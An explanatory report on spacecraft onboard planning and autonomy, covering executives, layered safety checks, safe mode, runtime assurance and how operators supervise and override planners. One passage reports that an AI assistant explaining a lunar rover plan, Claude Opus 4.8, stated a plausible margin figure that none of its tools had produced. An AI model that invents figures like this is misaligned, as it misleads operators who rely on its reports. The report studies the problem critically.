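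A more serious difference is that OBP will not schedule an activity that would take the predicted battery charge below its minimum, while plain reinforcement learning only penalizes breaking that limit. Suppose an image earns 1 point, taking it carries a 5% chance of draining the battery too far, and the penalty for that is 10 points. On average the image gains 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, so the policy learns to take it. The penalty has to exceed 20 points before the policy learns to skip the image, and the right penalty depends on a probability that engineers may not know.

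The lunar rover planner in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect. It searches for a route using rewards, without a trained policy, and treats a 24-hour time limit as a penalty that grows as time runs out. When the researchers forced it to visit the drill sites in a poor order, it returned a plan lasting 24.45 hours. Engineers can prevent this by blocking any choice that would break a limit, but that again requires a hand-written model of the limits.

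### Neural controllers in orbit

In 2025, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning controlled the movement of hardware in orbit, but they did no mission planning. In May, the US Naval Research Laboratory used one to move Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies around inside the International Space Station. In October, a team at the University of Würzburg used one to point a small satellite, InnoCube, in a chosen direction.

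The InnoCube team chose where the satellite should point, and the network only had to calculate repeatedly how hard to drive the reaction wheels. This is attitude control, which is handled by the lowest layer of a spacecraft's software. Pointing errors show up quickly, whereas a bad schedule can look fine for hours until the battery runs low. The InnoCube test is good evidence that a network trained in a simulator can work on a real satellite, but it provides no evidence about whether such a network could plan a satellite's daily activities.

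### The case for and against learned planners

Trained models are attractive mainly because they might cope with situations nobody modelled. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 52 recent studies, describes how engineers usually model objects and connections in advance for current space robots. If a target turns out to be in a different position or reacts differently to contact, people on the ground often have to reassess the task. The best support for learned planners here is the OrbitTAMP result, in which the large model handled an unfamiliar style of command that the hand-written rules could not. But the system already knew all the manoeuvres, so the test doesn't show how a language model would respond to an unfamiliar fault.

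Learned planners could also save modelling work. Claude wrote usable routes without anyone programming a route planner for it, and PLUTO's users do not have to write equations. But in an OrbitTAMP test, GPT-5.6 rarely produced a trajectory that matched the command when it was given only the command and the physical situation, without the form or the map of manoeuvres. The test was somewhat harsh, because the model hit its output limit on 158 of the 300 commands. Still, most of the lost performance came back when the researchers restored the form and the map, which were both made by people who understood rendezvous.

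These planners are promoted for their ability to handle unfamiliar inputs, but such inputs are also a weakness. Huang and colleagues note that data from real space operations are scarce, especially on anomalies and failures, and that methods trained on Earth do not transfer directly to weightlessness, harsh lighting and radiation. Simulators fill only part of the gap, because those with realistic images tend to model spacecraft motion poorly, while those that model motion well offer little support for images or physical contact.

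Language models can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Ho and colleagues tested this with an assistant that explains the lunar rover's plans but does not make them. They asked it 115 questions and measured how far the planner's output and the mission documents supported its answers. GPT-5.4 scored 26.7% on its own and 90.9% when it could consult the documents and run the planner. These scores are approximate because another language model marked the answers, and it agreed with human markers 87.8% of the time on a sample of 50. When asked how much time the plan had to spare, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 added that one drilling segment accounted for 1.4 hours of the margin, which an operator would have had little reason to doubt, but that figure had not come from any of its tools.

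The wording of a question also affected the assistant's answers. When the researchers asked in several ways how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes a wrong explanation. Testing one wording therefore does not establish how the model will respond to another.

This makes language models much harder to test than OBP, whose choices engineers can trace step by step. Engineers would have to estimate a language model's reliability from samples. PLUTO's 3 failures in 50 requests are consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 17%. More requests would narrow the range, but only for requests like those in the test, and engineers have no samples of faults that no spacecraft has yet had.

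## How a plan is executed and checked against safety limits

A valid plan can still go wrong while it runs if a switch sticks, a command gets lost, or the planner's model of the spacecraft contains a mistake. The executive handles many of these problems as it carries out the plan. Fault protection runs at a lower level and does not depend on the plan.

### One activity from start to finish

Remote Agent's executive ran a separate thread (a part of a program that runs alongside other parts) for each timeline in the plan, such as the camera's or the attitude control system's. Each type of activity had a procedure that specified a precondition for starting, the steps to carry out, and a postcondition for finishing.

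Pell and colleagues give the example of a picture that the camera may take only while the spacecraft keeps pointing at the target. The executive would handle it roughly as follows:

1. **Check.** When the turn towards the target ends, the executive starts the "keep pointing" activity. It then checks the picture's own precondition.
2. **Command.** It breaks the activity into basic commands and sends them to the flight software.
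3. **Monitor.** It determines whether each command worked, either from a direct reply or from Livingstone, the diagnosis program.
4. **Finish.** Once the picture is complete, it ends "keep pointing" and starts the turn to the next target.

If a step fails, the executive can try another method listed in the procedure. It can also use a repair that Livingstone recommends, if the repair does not interfere with other activities. If nothing works, the executive aborts the whole plan, ends every running activity, puts the spacecraft into a stable standby state and requests a new plan.

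Remote Agent both replanned and made repairs during its 1999 flight, in response to failures that engineers simulated with false readings. On 17 May the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The executive could not turn the camera off, so the planner wrote a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use. On 21 May an electronics unit appeared to fail, and Remote Agent fixed the unit by reactivating it.

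### Four layers of checks on EO-1

ASE's executive, SCL, checked every command before passing it on. It confirmed that the satellite was in the right state for the command, had enough power to avoid a drop in voltage, and would keep a safe battery margin. CASPER had already planned around the same constraints, but the satellite's state could have changed since then.

Chien and colleagues set out how four layers guarded against two hazards:

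| Layer | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument is exposed to the Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | Check that a switch-off command follows each switch-on command within the maximum time | Check which way the satellite points whenever the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans the switch-on and switch-off together, within the maximum time | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
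| SCL | Times the instrument and switches it off if it has been on too long | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
| Fault protection | Shuts the instrument down if it has been on too long | Puts the satellite into safe mode if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

The operators and CASPER checked the plan, while SCL and fault protection checked what was happening on the spacecraft. If a switch-off command got lost, the plan would still look correct, but SCL would send another command when its timer ran out.

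The layers were not fully independent. The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, which kept the two layers consistent but could copy a mistake from the model into the checks. Suppose an instrument can safely stay on for 20 minutes and an engineer types 200 into the model. CASPER and a check generated from the model would both accept a plan that left the instrument on for three hours. Fault protection would still shut it down if its own limit was right. Spacecraft engineers, operators and ASE's developers reviewed the safeguards, which gave them a chance to spot a wrong number.

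ASE ran on EO-1's second processor, so the main processor could keep running the satellite if ASE crashed or ran out of memory. This separation did not protect against harmful commands, which ASE could still send to the main processor, so the layered checks had to stop them.

### Fault protection and safe mode

NASA's software engineering handbook collects several NASA centres' requirements for safe mode. A spacecraft in this state must hold a stable temperature and orientation, generate at least as much power as it uses, accept commands and send a signal to Earth. The signal may be intermittent, but its timing must be predictable. JPL requires the spacecraft to be able to stay in safe mode long enough to cover the gaps between contacts, typically 14 days.

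Fault protection must keep working during that time, because a real fault could still follow even if an operator's mistake put the spacecraft into safe mode. If the computer keeps failing to restart, each new attempt must use less of the information saved before the failure, since that information may be the cause.

Safe mode can be faulty. The handbook cites the loss of NASA's Lewis satellite, which investigators traced to a flawed safe mode in its attitude control system. The operators relied on that mode without proof that it worked and did not monitor the satellite closely enough. On the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, engineers found after launch that a solar flare could corrupt several identical copies of the computer's files at once. The spacecraft might have needed those files to enter safe mode.

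Because safe mode interrupts a mission's work, Ludwig and colleagues are designing software that would avoid it where possible. If a reaction wheel developed too much friction, for instance, the software could choose observations that needed gentler turns. It could take only actions that operators can reverse or whose consequences are limited and well understood, so it could not permanently switch to a backup wheel. The decision-making part exists only as a design.

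### When missions suspend safe mode

Stopping is dangerous when a spacecraft has only one chance to do something. JPL's rules therefore require fault protection to try to complete an event on time if the ground cannot help with it. Cassini's restartable engine burn at Saturn was an early example.

New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. NASA attributed this to a timing flaw in the command sequence and found no fault in the hardware or software. The Space Review reports that the spacecraft had become overloaded by writing and compressing data at the same time. Engineers brought it out of safe mode the next day, but observations did not resume until 7 July. Even a one-day recovery would have been too slow on the day of the flyby. The team had disabled safe mode for the encounter. After a serious fault, the spacecraft would switch to its backup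 computer, signal for help and continue its observations.

NASA's lunar orbiter LADEE faced a similar problem in October 2013, when it had to fire its engine to enter orbit around the Moon. In *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, Cannon, Berg and colleagues estimated that the mission could still meet most of its scientific objectives if the burn was five minutes late, only the minimum if it was 15 minutes late, and none if it was more than 20 minutes late. Normal fault protection would have turned the spacecraft away from the direction it needed for the burn, so the team set most of the automatic responses to report faults without acting on them.

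The team kept or changed the responses that could help the burn succeed. If the software that estimated LADEE's orientation stopped working, the computer would now reboot, because the team could not trust a burn in an unknown direction. A reboot normally led to safe mode, so for this manoeuvre they changed the startup commands to make LADEE turn back to the burn direction and prepare to fire.

The spacecraft would come out from behind the Moon only about five minutes before the burn, so operators would have little time to diagnose a problem. They planned to watch five telemetry signals that showed whether the engine was firing. If at least four showed that it was not, they would run through a fixed set of remedies without first finding the cause. These included stopping the command sequence, resetting a circuit breaker, switching to a spare valve coil and sending the burn sequence again.

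The four-out-of-five rule made it very unlikely that bad readings would lead operators to interrupt a good burn. Suppose each signal is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least four are wrong is about 1 in 20 million. But if the engine really has stopped, two wrong signals are enough to prevent a response, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000. Cannon and colleagues accepted this imbalance because stopping a good burn could have ended the mission. The burn went as planned, so nobody had to use the remedies.

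### Replanning after a fault

LADEE's team prepared its responses by hand for one manoeuvre. In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, Aaseng, Do and colleagues (2023) describe the Vehicle System Manager, a prototype that works out the new plan itself. They built it for Gateway, a space station NASA planned to put near the Moon, and tested it on an engine burn.

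In the test, the burn takes 4 minutes with the main engine and 60 minutes with a set of weaker backup engines. The backup engines must be warm to fire, so the plan starts heating them 90 minutes before ignition whether or not anything has failed. The main engine has two separate control paths, each with a switch that can open temporarily and a controller card that can fail permanently.

When the diagnosis software reports a fault, the manager first treats it as temporary. It runs a recovery procedure, such as opening and closing the switch, and waits to see whether the fault disappears. After three failed attempts, it classes the fault as permanent and checks what the spacecraft has lost. If only one of the two control paths has failed, the main engine still works and the plan stays the same. If both have failed, the manager calls the planner.

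Two temporary faults, one in each path, can look like the loss of the main engine, so the manager has to finish its recovery attempts before replanning. Each attempt takes time, which would be a problem if the faults appeared just before ignition.

Switching to the backup engines affects much more than the burn:

- The original plan turns off the main engine's heaters from 20 minutes before ignition. If the engine fails before then, the planner removes this activity. If it has already begun, the planner has to extend it until an hour after the longer burn.
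- The burn must take place in a "thermal excursion", a period of at most two hours outside the station's normal thermal conditions. The next such period cannot begin until ten hours after the first ends. Since the burn now ends 56 minutes later, the earliest start for the next period also moves back by 56 minutes.
- Two of the three experiments after the burn need that second period. In one scenario, the planner could not keep two experiments in their preferred order and also run the first while a large antenna on Earth was in view. It kept the order, as its priorities required, and dropped the transmission of the first experiment's data.

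The manager produced a correct plan in all seven scenarios. But Aaseng and colleagues gave it an easy diagnosis problem, because the software could always identify each fault exactly and the backup engines never failed. Four possible faults produce only 15 combinations, but 20 produce more than a million, and engineers could not write a recovery procedure for each. Aaseng and colleagues suggest linking procedures to the capability the spacecraft has lost instead of the exact fault, though engineers would still have to work out the right response to each loss.

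### The Remote Agent deadlock

All of these systems depend on the executive continuing to run. On Deep Space 1 in 1999, Remote Agent's executive stopped partway through a plan because of an error in its code.

The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that it ran smoothly through the simulated camera fault, the new plan and the start of an ion engine burn. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not sent the expected command to turn the engine off.

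The cause was a timing error between two threads in the executive, each of which waited for signals from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, show the faulty code. One thread repeated these steps:

1. Compare a count of the signals received with the count saved earlier.
2. If the count has not changed, sleep until the next signal.
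3. Save the new count and send a signal to the other thread.

The thread checked the count first so that it would not miss a signal that arrived while it was busy. But a signal could still arrive between this check and the thread going to sleep. That signal had no effect, because a signal could only wake a thread that was already asleep. The first thread then slept, waiting for another signal from the second, while the second waited for a signal from the first. Neither could continue, a situation called a deadlock.

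The code lacked mutual exclusion, which prevents one thread from interfering while another completes a critical piece of work. If the programmers had protected the check and the start of the sleep this way, no signal could have arrived between them.

Tests missed the error because the gap was very short, and whether a signal fell into it depended on how the processor divided its time among the running tasks. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the error. Even if flight conditions had been identical, 3,000 clean runs could have ruled out only failure rates of about 1 in 1,000 or higher, at 95% confidence. The conditions were also slightly different, and small differences in timing can make this kind of error much more or less likely.

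In 1997, Havelund and colleagues examined another part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which threads can run. They found five errors, including one with the same gap between checking for a signal and going to sleep. The code that failed in flight was written after that study ended, and nobody examined it in the same way. After the failure, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center, including people who remembered the 1997 error, found the new one in a weekend without being told where it was.

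Telemetry showed that the spacecraft was healthy and the rest of Remote Agent was still working. The missing command had broken no safety limit, so the people monitoring the plan on the ground noticed the problem before any automatic protection did. They used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to collect more information. Then they stopped the experiment, which they could do with a single command. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the cause. JPL's account gives the software more credit, quoting a team member who said Remote Agent had supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug.

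The engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the team decided not to send it because they had not tested it enough. Instead, they designed a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, tested it overnight and prepared a procedure in case the deadlock happened again. Remote Agent ran the experiment on Friday 21 May with the error still in its code. The deadlock did not recur, but a message about the ion engine's state went missing, and Remote Agent stopped trying to start the engine. Its record of the engine's state was then wrong, but this did no harm, and the experiment met all its objectives.

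### Runtime assurance

Engineers could in principle have found the deadlock by examining Remote Agent's code. They would have much less to examine in a neural network. Runtime assurance lets them use a neural network as a controller without proving that it always behaves safely. While the network runs, a monitor checks how close the spacecraft is to its safety limits. If the spacecraft gets too close to one, the monitor switches control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified.

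The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the violation. Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a satellite and must stay at least 50 metres away. The simple controller does nothing except brake. It has to take over at this distance:

switching distance = minimum distance + v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the spacecraft's highest possible speed before braking, t is the delay before braking starts, and a is the rate at which it can slow down. At 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and braking at 0.01 metres per second squared, the spacecraft travels 1 metre during the delay and 12.5 metres while braking. The monitor must switch controllers at 63.5 metres. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the braking controller, however complicated the other controller is.

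The simple controller must also suit the situation. Braking may be safe near a satellite, but safe mode, LADEE's usual response to a fault, could have left the spacecraft without a lunar orbit.

Runtime assurance protects only against hazards the monitor can measure correctly, which is its main weakness. If the distance sensor reads 10 metres too high, the monitor switches to the braking controller when the spacecraft is really 53.5 metres away. The controller works as designed, but the spacecraft stops 40 metres from the satellite, 10 metres inside the limit. Engineers can add 10 metres to the switching distance if they know the error will never be larger than that. But if the sensor sticks at a reading of 100 metres, the monitor never switches.

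The monitor also cannot respond to a hazard it was not designed to measure. A monitor that checked only Deep Space 1's temperature, power and orientation would probably have missed the deadlock, because the spacecraft was healthy throughout. To catch it, the monitor would have needed the engine's planned stop time.

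## How operators supervise and override the spacecraft

On Deep Space 1, people on the ground noticed that Remote Agent had missed a command, and they could stop the experiment because they had telemetry, a radio link and enough time. Operators of a spacecraft that replans on board often lack at least one of these, so they supervise mostly before a plan starts, by limiting what the software may decide. While the plan runs, they can intervene only when in contact with the spacecraft. Afterwards, they have to work out what the software did and why.

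Engineers distinguish between a person "in the loop", who approves each decision before the spacecraft acts on it, and a person "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong. The engineers who reviewed Claude's routes for Perseverance were in the loop. In Orbit Aerospace, a California startup, wants to move operators onto the loop with its onboard software, INTELLACT. The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy* reports that the company's chief technology officer argues people will not be able to monitor every satellite as the numbers grow. But a person on the loop needs a link to the spacecraft. EO-1's eight daily contacts added up to 80 minutes, so its operators could watch it live for less than 6% of the day.

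### Before execution

Operators can shape an onboard plan through several kinds of instruction. The examples here are illustrative.

| Instruction | Example | What a poor choice can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Photograph Mount Etna | The spacecraft carries out work nobody needs |
| Priority | Eruptions rank above routine mapping | A false detection displaces wanted images |
| Time window | Start the drive between 11:00 and 13:00 | If the window is too narrow, one delay removes the drive |
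| Dependency | Take the panorama only after the drive | Without it, the rover may photograph the old site |
| Battery floor | Never plan to go below 500 Wh | Too high a floor wastes energy, and too low a floor leaves no reserve for a fault |
| Forbidden action | Never turn while the instrument covers are open | The software may still do anything the rule fails to mention |

An activity with a low priority can still run. In the earlier energy example, activity D had the lowest priority of the four, but OBP still scheduled it whenever enough energy was left over. Operators who never want an activity to run have to leave it out or write a constraint that excludes it.

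They also have to write down decisions that teams usually settle by talking. If a probe mapping a moon detected an eruption on a conventional mission, scientists and engineers would meet to argue about whether to interrupt the map. An onboard planner needs the answer in advance, including how much of the map the scientists would give up.

In 2022, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, described how a team at JPL would prepare such instructions. They used an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where plumes of material might erupt during a flyby. A radio signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so nobody on Earth could respond to a plume in time. The team would prepare for each flyby as follows:

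1. Scientists add goals and rank them. They may ask for more than the spacecraft can do, because the planner will leave out the lowest-ranked goals.
2. A copy of the onboard planner runs on the ground for the most likely case and shows which goals fit.
3. The team enters what could vary, such as how long activities take, how much power they use, how many plumes appear and how often a camera fails.
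4. A program picks random values for all of these, simulates the flyby, and repeats this many times.
5. The team sorts the results into groups, looks at how likely each group is, and investigates the bad ones.
6. It changes the goals and runs the simulations again, until it is satisfied and sends the goals to the spacecraft.

If a scientist adds an observation of a plume, the display might show that two older observations are now less likely to be completed. The team can then decide whether the new observation is worth that risk. The team can also define success for the whole mission in numbers, such as observing at least ten plumes, and see whether the new observation helps meet that target.

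The simulations cover only the variation that people think to enter. If nobody enters the possibility that a sensor reads low, no simulated flyby will include it. The simulations can also miss rare outcomes: one with a 1 in 1,000 chance has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 simulations. Castano and colleagues designed their system to run anything from a handful of simulations to hundreds of thousands. Running more makes rare outcomes more likely to appear, but it doesn't add variation that nobody entered.

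### During execution

Once a plan is running, operators can override it at several levels.

| Override | What happens next | Example in flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start or stop one activity | The planner has to fit the rest of the plan around the change | EO-1's operators started a transmission by hand in July 2004 |
| Cancel or change a goal | The planner computes a new plan | Operators could send ASE new goals |
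| Stop the planning software | The ordinary flight software keeps the spacecraft running | Remote Agent, May 1999 |
| Return to fixed commands | A timed sequence takes over | Perseverance, November 2023 |

Stopping an activity halfway may leave an instrument switched on or a cover open, so an abort needs its own clean-up commands. A cancelled goal may come back. If operators cancel a follow-up image of Etna but leave the detection rule in place, the next image with hot pixels will produce the goal again. They also have to disable the rule or remove Etna from the list.

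Switching the planner off leaves the spacecraft without a plan. An Earth satellite that idles for a few hours may lose only images. A Mars rover still has to sleep, wake and keep its equipment warm, so operators need a complete command sequence ready before they switch the planner off. A probe on a flyby cannot stop and wait.

**The delay on EO-1.** An override works only if it arrives before the action it is meant to stop:

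time until the action > time until telemetry arrives + time to understand it + time until the next chance to send a command

If EO-1's eight daily ten-minute contacts were evenly spaced, the gaps between them lasted 170 minutes. CASPER took about 8 minutes to plan an observation. If it started just after a contact ended, it could finish more than two and a half hours before operators had a chance to object.

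Operators in the next contact could see live telemetry, which describes the satellite at that moment. The record of what had happened during the gap took about a day to become available. Take a decision that CASPER made five minutes after a contact ended:

| How operators learned of it | Earliest time an override could arrive |
| --- | --- |
| Live telemetry, with a response in the same contact | 2 hours 45 minutes to 2 hours 55 minutes after the decision |
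| Live telemetry, followed by an hour of analysis | 5 hours 45 minutes |
| Recorded telemetry | More than 24 hours |

CASPER typically worked out the detailed steps of an observation about six hours before it was due. If it made a mistake then, operators who needed an hour to think would have had 15 minutes to spare. Operators who relied on recorded telemetry would have learned of the mistake about 18 hours after the observation.

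Operators could override the goals that ASE added for itself more easily than some of its routine plan repairs. A follow-up image often had to wait a day or two for the satellite's next pass over the target, so operators had several contacts in which to cancel it. But if a false storage reading led CASPER to delete an observation due in an hour, nobody could restore it in time.

On Mars, the daily planning cycle limits how quickly operators can intervene more than the signal delay does. Curiosity's team normally sends commands once per Martian day (sol), in the morning. Perseverance's onboard planner (OBP) revises the rover's plan about 16 times a sol. If Perseverance's team also sent commands once a sol, all of those revisions would take effect before operators could respond. At Neptune, a round-trip signal would take more than eight hours, so operators could control a short flyby only through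 instructions sent beforehand.

### What operators need to know about a decision

CASPER reported its decisions in a 248-byte telemetry packet, about as much data as two or three sentences of plain text. The packet recorded the repair CASPER had chosen but not the alternatives.

Suppose the packet shows that CASPER deleted an observation of a flood and that the number of conflicts fell from one to zero. Operators can tell that the plan is valid again and that they have lost the image, but not whether CASPER could have moved the observation instead. The packet fits three explanations, which call for different responses. There may have been no other time available, in which case deleting the observation was right. CASPER's rules of thumb may have favoured deletion, in which case engineers should adjust them. Or the storage reading may have been wrong, in which case there was never a conflict.

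To tell them apart, operators would need:

- the reading or event that started the change, and the spacecraft's estimated state at the time;
- the goals and priorities in force;
- the options the planner rejected, with the constraint each would have broken;
- the result the planner expected, so that people can compare it with what happened.

Rejected options take up most of the space. If a planner makes ten repairs, considers 50 options for each and uses 20 bytes to describe an option, the list comes to 10,000 bytes, or about 40 of CASPER's packets. A satellite with a fast link can easily send that much, but a probe at Neptune can send so little that the list would leave less room for scientific data.

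The spacecraft can send less data by transmitting only the planner's inputs, and operators can then repeat the calculation on the ground. This works if the planner, like OBP, always makes the same choice from the same inputs. Castano and colleagues note that using the flight code for this reproduces the behaviour accurately but explains little, because a person still has to work out which of many inputs mattered.

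The inputs can also be too large to send. A spacecraft may use an image detector because it cannot transmit every image. For example, operators could not repeat ASE's analysis of the images it had discarded.

### After execution

Engineers can check a fixed sequence by predicting its one outcome and comparing that with the telemetry. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that an onboard planner makes this check much harder. A small difference in temperature or battery charge can lead to a very different plan, and both plans may be correct. If an activity did not run, there may be a fault, or the planner may have correctly left it out.

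The planner can also hide a fault by working around it. If a rover's battery loses a little capacity each month, the planner might drop one optional photograph, then two. Every plan still obeys its constraints and completes the most important work, so operators will miss the fault unless they check the battery itself as well as whether the plan succeeded.

Castano and colleagues designed tools for this second half of the job. The main one shows which activities the planner scheduled, which of them ran, and how the planner's predicted states compare with those the spacecraft later reported. It then searches thousands of simulations run before the flyby for those that most resemble what happened. If the real battery charge is lower than in all the simulations that followed the same plan, the planner probably worked correctly but the power system needs attention. Engineers responsible for power,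 heat and data storage would have similar displays.

Another program estimates what the telemetry leaves out. It combines the data that arrived with models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its software, then looks for the explanation that fits best. Castano and colleagues apply this to a plume detector that keeps finding nothing, which may mean that Triton is quiet or that someone set the detector's threshold too high.

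Suppose, to use invented numbers, that scientists expect a plume in 20% of observations and a working detector finds 90% of them. The chance that it finds nothing in 20 observations is then 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. A detector with a badly wrong threshold would find nothing every time. Engineers who had put the chance of such a mistake at 1% should now put it at about 35%. That justifies using some transmission time to send a few of the original images, although the detector could be working and plumes could be rarer than the scientists believed.

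JPL tested these methods with its own spacecraft operators and scientists in a "design simulation", a rehearsal of future operations with mock-ups of the software. Over several days, the participants managed an imaginary spacecraft through a series of flybys of Neptune and Triton. They set its goals, received its data and tried to explain its behaviour.

Castano and colleagues report that the results largely supported the new tools. Operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions with confidence. Early tests also showed that teams worked much better when they added an "autonomy engineer", a specialist who knows both the onboard software and traditional operations. When an observation is missing, this person can explain to a scientist how the priorities led to that result, or explain to a programmer that the scientist intended something else.

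These findings are encouraging but fairly weak. The people who designed the tools also ran the tests, and the 2023 account gives no figure for how often operators' explanations were right. Operators' confidence is a poor substitute for that figure because they can be confident and wrong, particularly when a tool offers a plausible explanation. A stronger test would be to hide faults in the simulated spacecraft and count how many the operators find.

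The tools also deal mainly with planning and scheduling. Castano and colleagues say operators will need others for event detection, event-triggered observations, and the software that diagnoses and repairs faults. Through these functions a spacecraft determines what has happened and adds its own goals, so supervision of goal generation is less developed than supervision of scheduling.

### Perseverance's tools and its return to fixed sequences

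Perseverance's operators already use simpler versions of some of these tools. Cocpit lets scientists and engineers build an activity plan together. Copilot simulates how the rover might carry out the plan and shows the range of results. Operators who work with a greedy scheduler constantly need to know why an activity was not scheduled. Crosscheck identifies the constraints that kept the activity out and suggests which ones they could relax. After a drive, a three-dimensional display called Caspian shows the paths the rover's navigation software computed and the terrain it classed as dangerous.

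If Crosscheck shows that a photograph could not be scheduled because its window closes 15 minutes too early, a scientist can decide whether the lighting would still be good enough a little later. Without that explanation, the team might raise the photograph's priority, which would not extend the window and could displace another activity.

Staff also had to learn to read the rover's behaviour differently. Under master sequences, an activity that failed to run usually meant that something had gone wrong, but under OBP it may mean that a drive ran long and the planner skipped the activity as instructed. People trained on the old format could spend a morning investigating a correct decision. A more dangerous possibility is that a team used to skipped activities may overlook a real fault. JPL introduced OBP in stages, so operators dealt with the simplest changes first.

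The team had used OBP for only about five weeks when it put the rover back on master sequences for the solar conjunction of November 2023. During conjunction, operators could not count on correcting a bad decision the next day, and a fixed sequence of light work is easier to predict than a plan that changes 16 times a sol. This caution was reasonable given how little experience the team had with OBP on Mars.

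OBP's first year on Mars therefore included no long period without help from the ground. Its good record comes from a time when people could usually look at the data after each sol and step in.

### Rules that require an override

Under NASA's human-rating requirements, which a crewed spacecraft must meet before NASA certifies it, the crew must be able to manually override the higher-level software, including automatic changes of mode or configuration and even the automatic start of an abort. People elsewhere, such as flight controllers, must also be able to monitor and control the spacecraft remotely when this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe.

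The crew may override the automation unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. If a rocket is breaking up and the capsule has a second to escape, for example, waiting for a person could kill the crew. NASA's rules also require the spacecraft to carry out its life-saving functions without help from Earth. NASA leaves engineers to work out, case by case, when a handover is safe.

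These requirements do not cover uncrewed probes, whose safeguards depend largely on the standards and rules each project adopts. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union do require space stations, a term that includes satellites and probes, to have equipment that lets ground operators stop their transmissions by command. The rule is meant to prevent radio interference, but a spacecraft that cannot receive commands would have difficulty complying with it.

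### AstroForge's plan to fly without commands

AstroForge, a California company that wants to mine asteroids for platinum and similar metals, plans to do almost entirely without override. According to Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, its autonomy software, Solo, will first run in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2, where it will receive live data and make decisions that the spacecraft does not carry out. A second spacecraft, Autonomy-1, is then supposed to complete its whole mission after leaving the rocket "without a single command from the ground". It would send telemetry to Earth, but it may not carry a receiver for commands.

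DeepSpace-2 had not launched by early December 2026. It is due to travel with IM-3, a Moon mission by Intuitive Machines, whose chief executive is aiming for March or April 2027, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*. NASA's launch schedule also lists IM-3 for early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). AstroForge's home page now gives 2027, although the description below still gives the fourth quarter of 2026.

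The delay leaves the company at most about nine months to collect Solo's decisions, find its mistakes and correct them, if DeepSpace-2 leaves in April and Autonomy-1 is to fly before the end of 2027. DeepSpace-2 also has to travel millions of kilometres to its asteroid, so data from the approach, the most difficult part of its mission, may arrive too late to help.

AstroForge describes DeepSpace-2 as low-cost, autonomous and built to fly often. A company with many cheap spacecraft has an obvious interest in autonomy, since it could avoid paying a team of operators and renting large antennas for each one. Signal delay is a much weaker reason, because a signal takes only 67 seconds to travel 20 million kilometres, the maximum range AstroForge gives for DeepSpace-2's radio.

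AstroForge lost contact with its earlier probe, Odin, soon after launching it in February 2025. Engadget's *The first private asteroid mission probe is probably lost in deep space* reports technical problems at the main ground station in Australia, though AstroForge said faults on Odin could have contributed. A spacecraft that needed no commands could have continued its mission despite the ground station problems.

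Odin cost $3.5 million, compared with more than $100 million for EO-1. If Autonomy-1 is similarly cheap, the company can accept a higher risk of losing it than NASA could accept for a planetary probe. Having no receiver also protects a spacecraft from hackers and from faulty commands sent by its own operators. The Soviet Union lost its Mars probe Phobos 1 in 1988 after controllers sent it such a command.

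The flight record of onboard planners gives little support for removing the ground's ability to help. Experienced teams had tested Remote Agent and ASE at length, yet Remote Agent's deadlock and ASE's wrong transceiver limit appeared only in flight. People on the ground had to deal with both. On Autonomy-1, an error of either kind would be permanent unless Solo could recover by itself.

Without a receiver, the mission would lose more than the ability to overrule a decision:

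- **Software corrections.** Engineers could see a bug in the telemetry and have no way to fix it.
- **New information.** If telescopes on Earth refined the orbit of a target asteroid, or trackers predicted a close approach to another spacecraft, nobody could pass this on.
- **Recovery from safe mode.** Solo would have to decide for itself when to resume work, using the same sensors that may have caused the trouble.
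- **Two-way tracking.** Ground stations commonly measure a probe's distance by sending a signal that the probe returns. With one-way signals, the measurement depends on the probe's own clock, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts the result by 300 metres. Solo could navigate by pictures of stars and asteroids, but the ground would have a weaker check on its answer.
- **Silence on request.** If the transmitter interfered with another spacecraft, the ground could not turn it off.

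AstroForge would still need ground stations with this design, because someone has to receive the telemetry to find out whether the mission worked. To receive it, they must know where to point the antenna. Within days of Odin's launch, uncertainty about its position had become one of the obstacles to hearing from it again.

Autonomy-1 would not be the first mission to fly without commands from the ground, since Sputnik 1 took none in 1957. But Sputnik 1 did little except transmit, and Autonomy-1 would be new in having real decisions to make that nobody could change. AstroForge could demonstrate most of this with a working receiver that its operators used only to try to save the spacecraft if Solo failed. A successful mission would still have needed no commands.

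## Accidents in which spacecraft software acted on misread data

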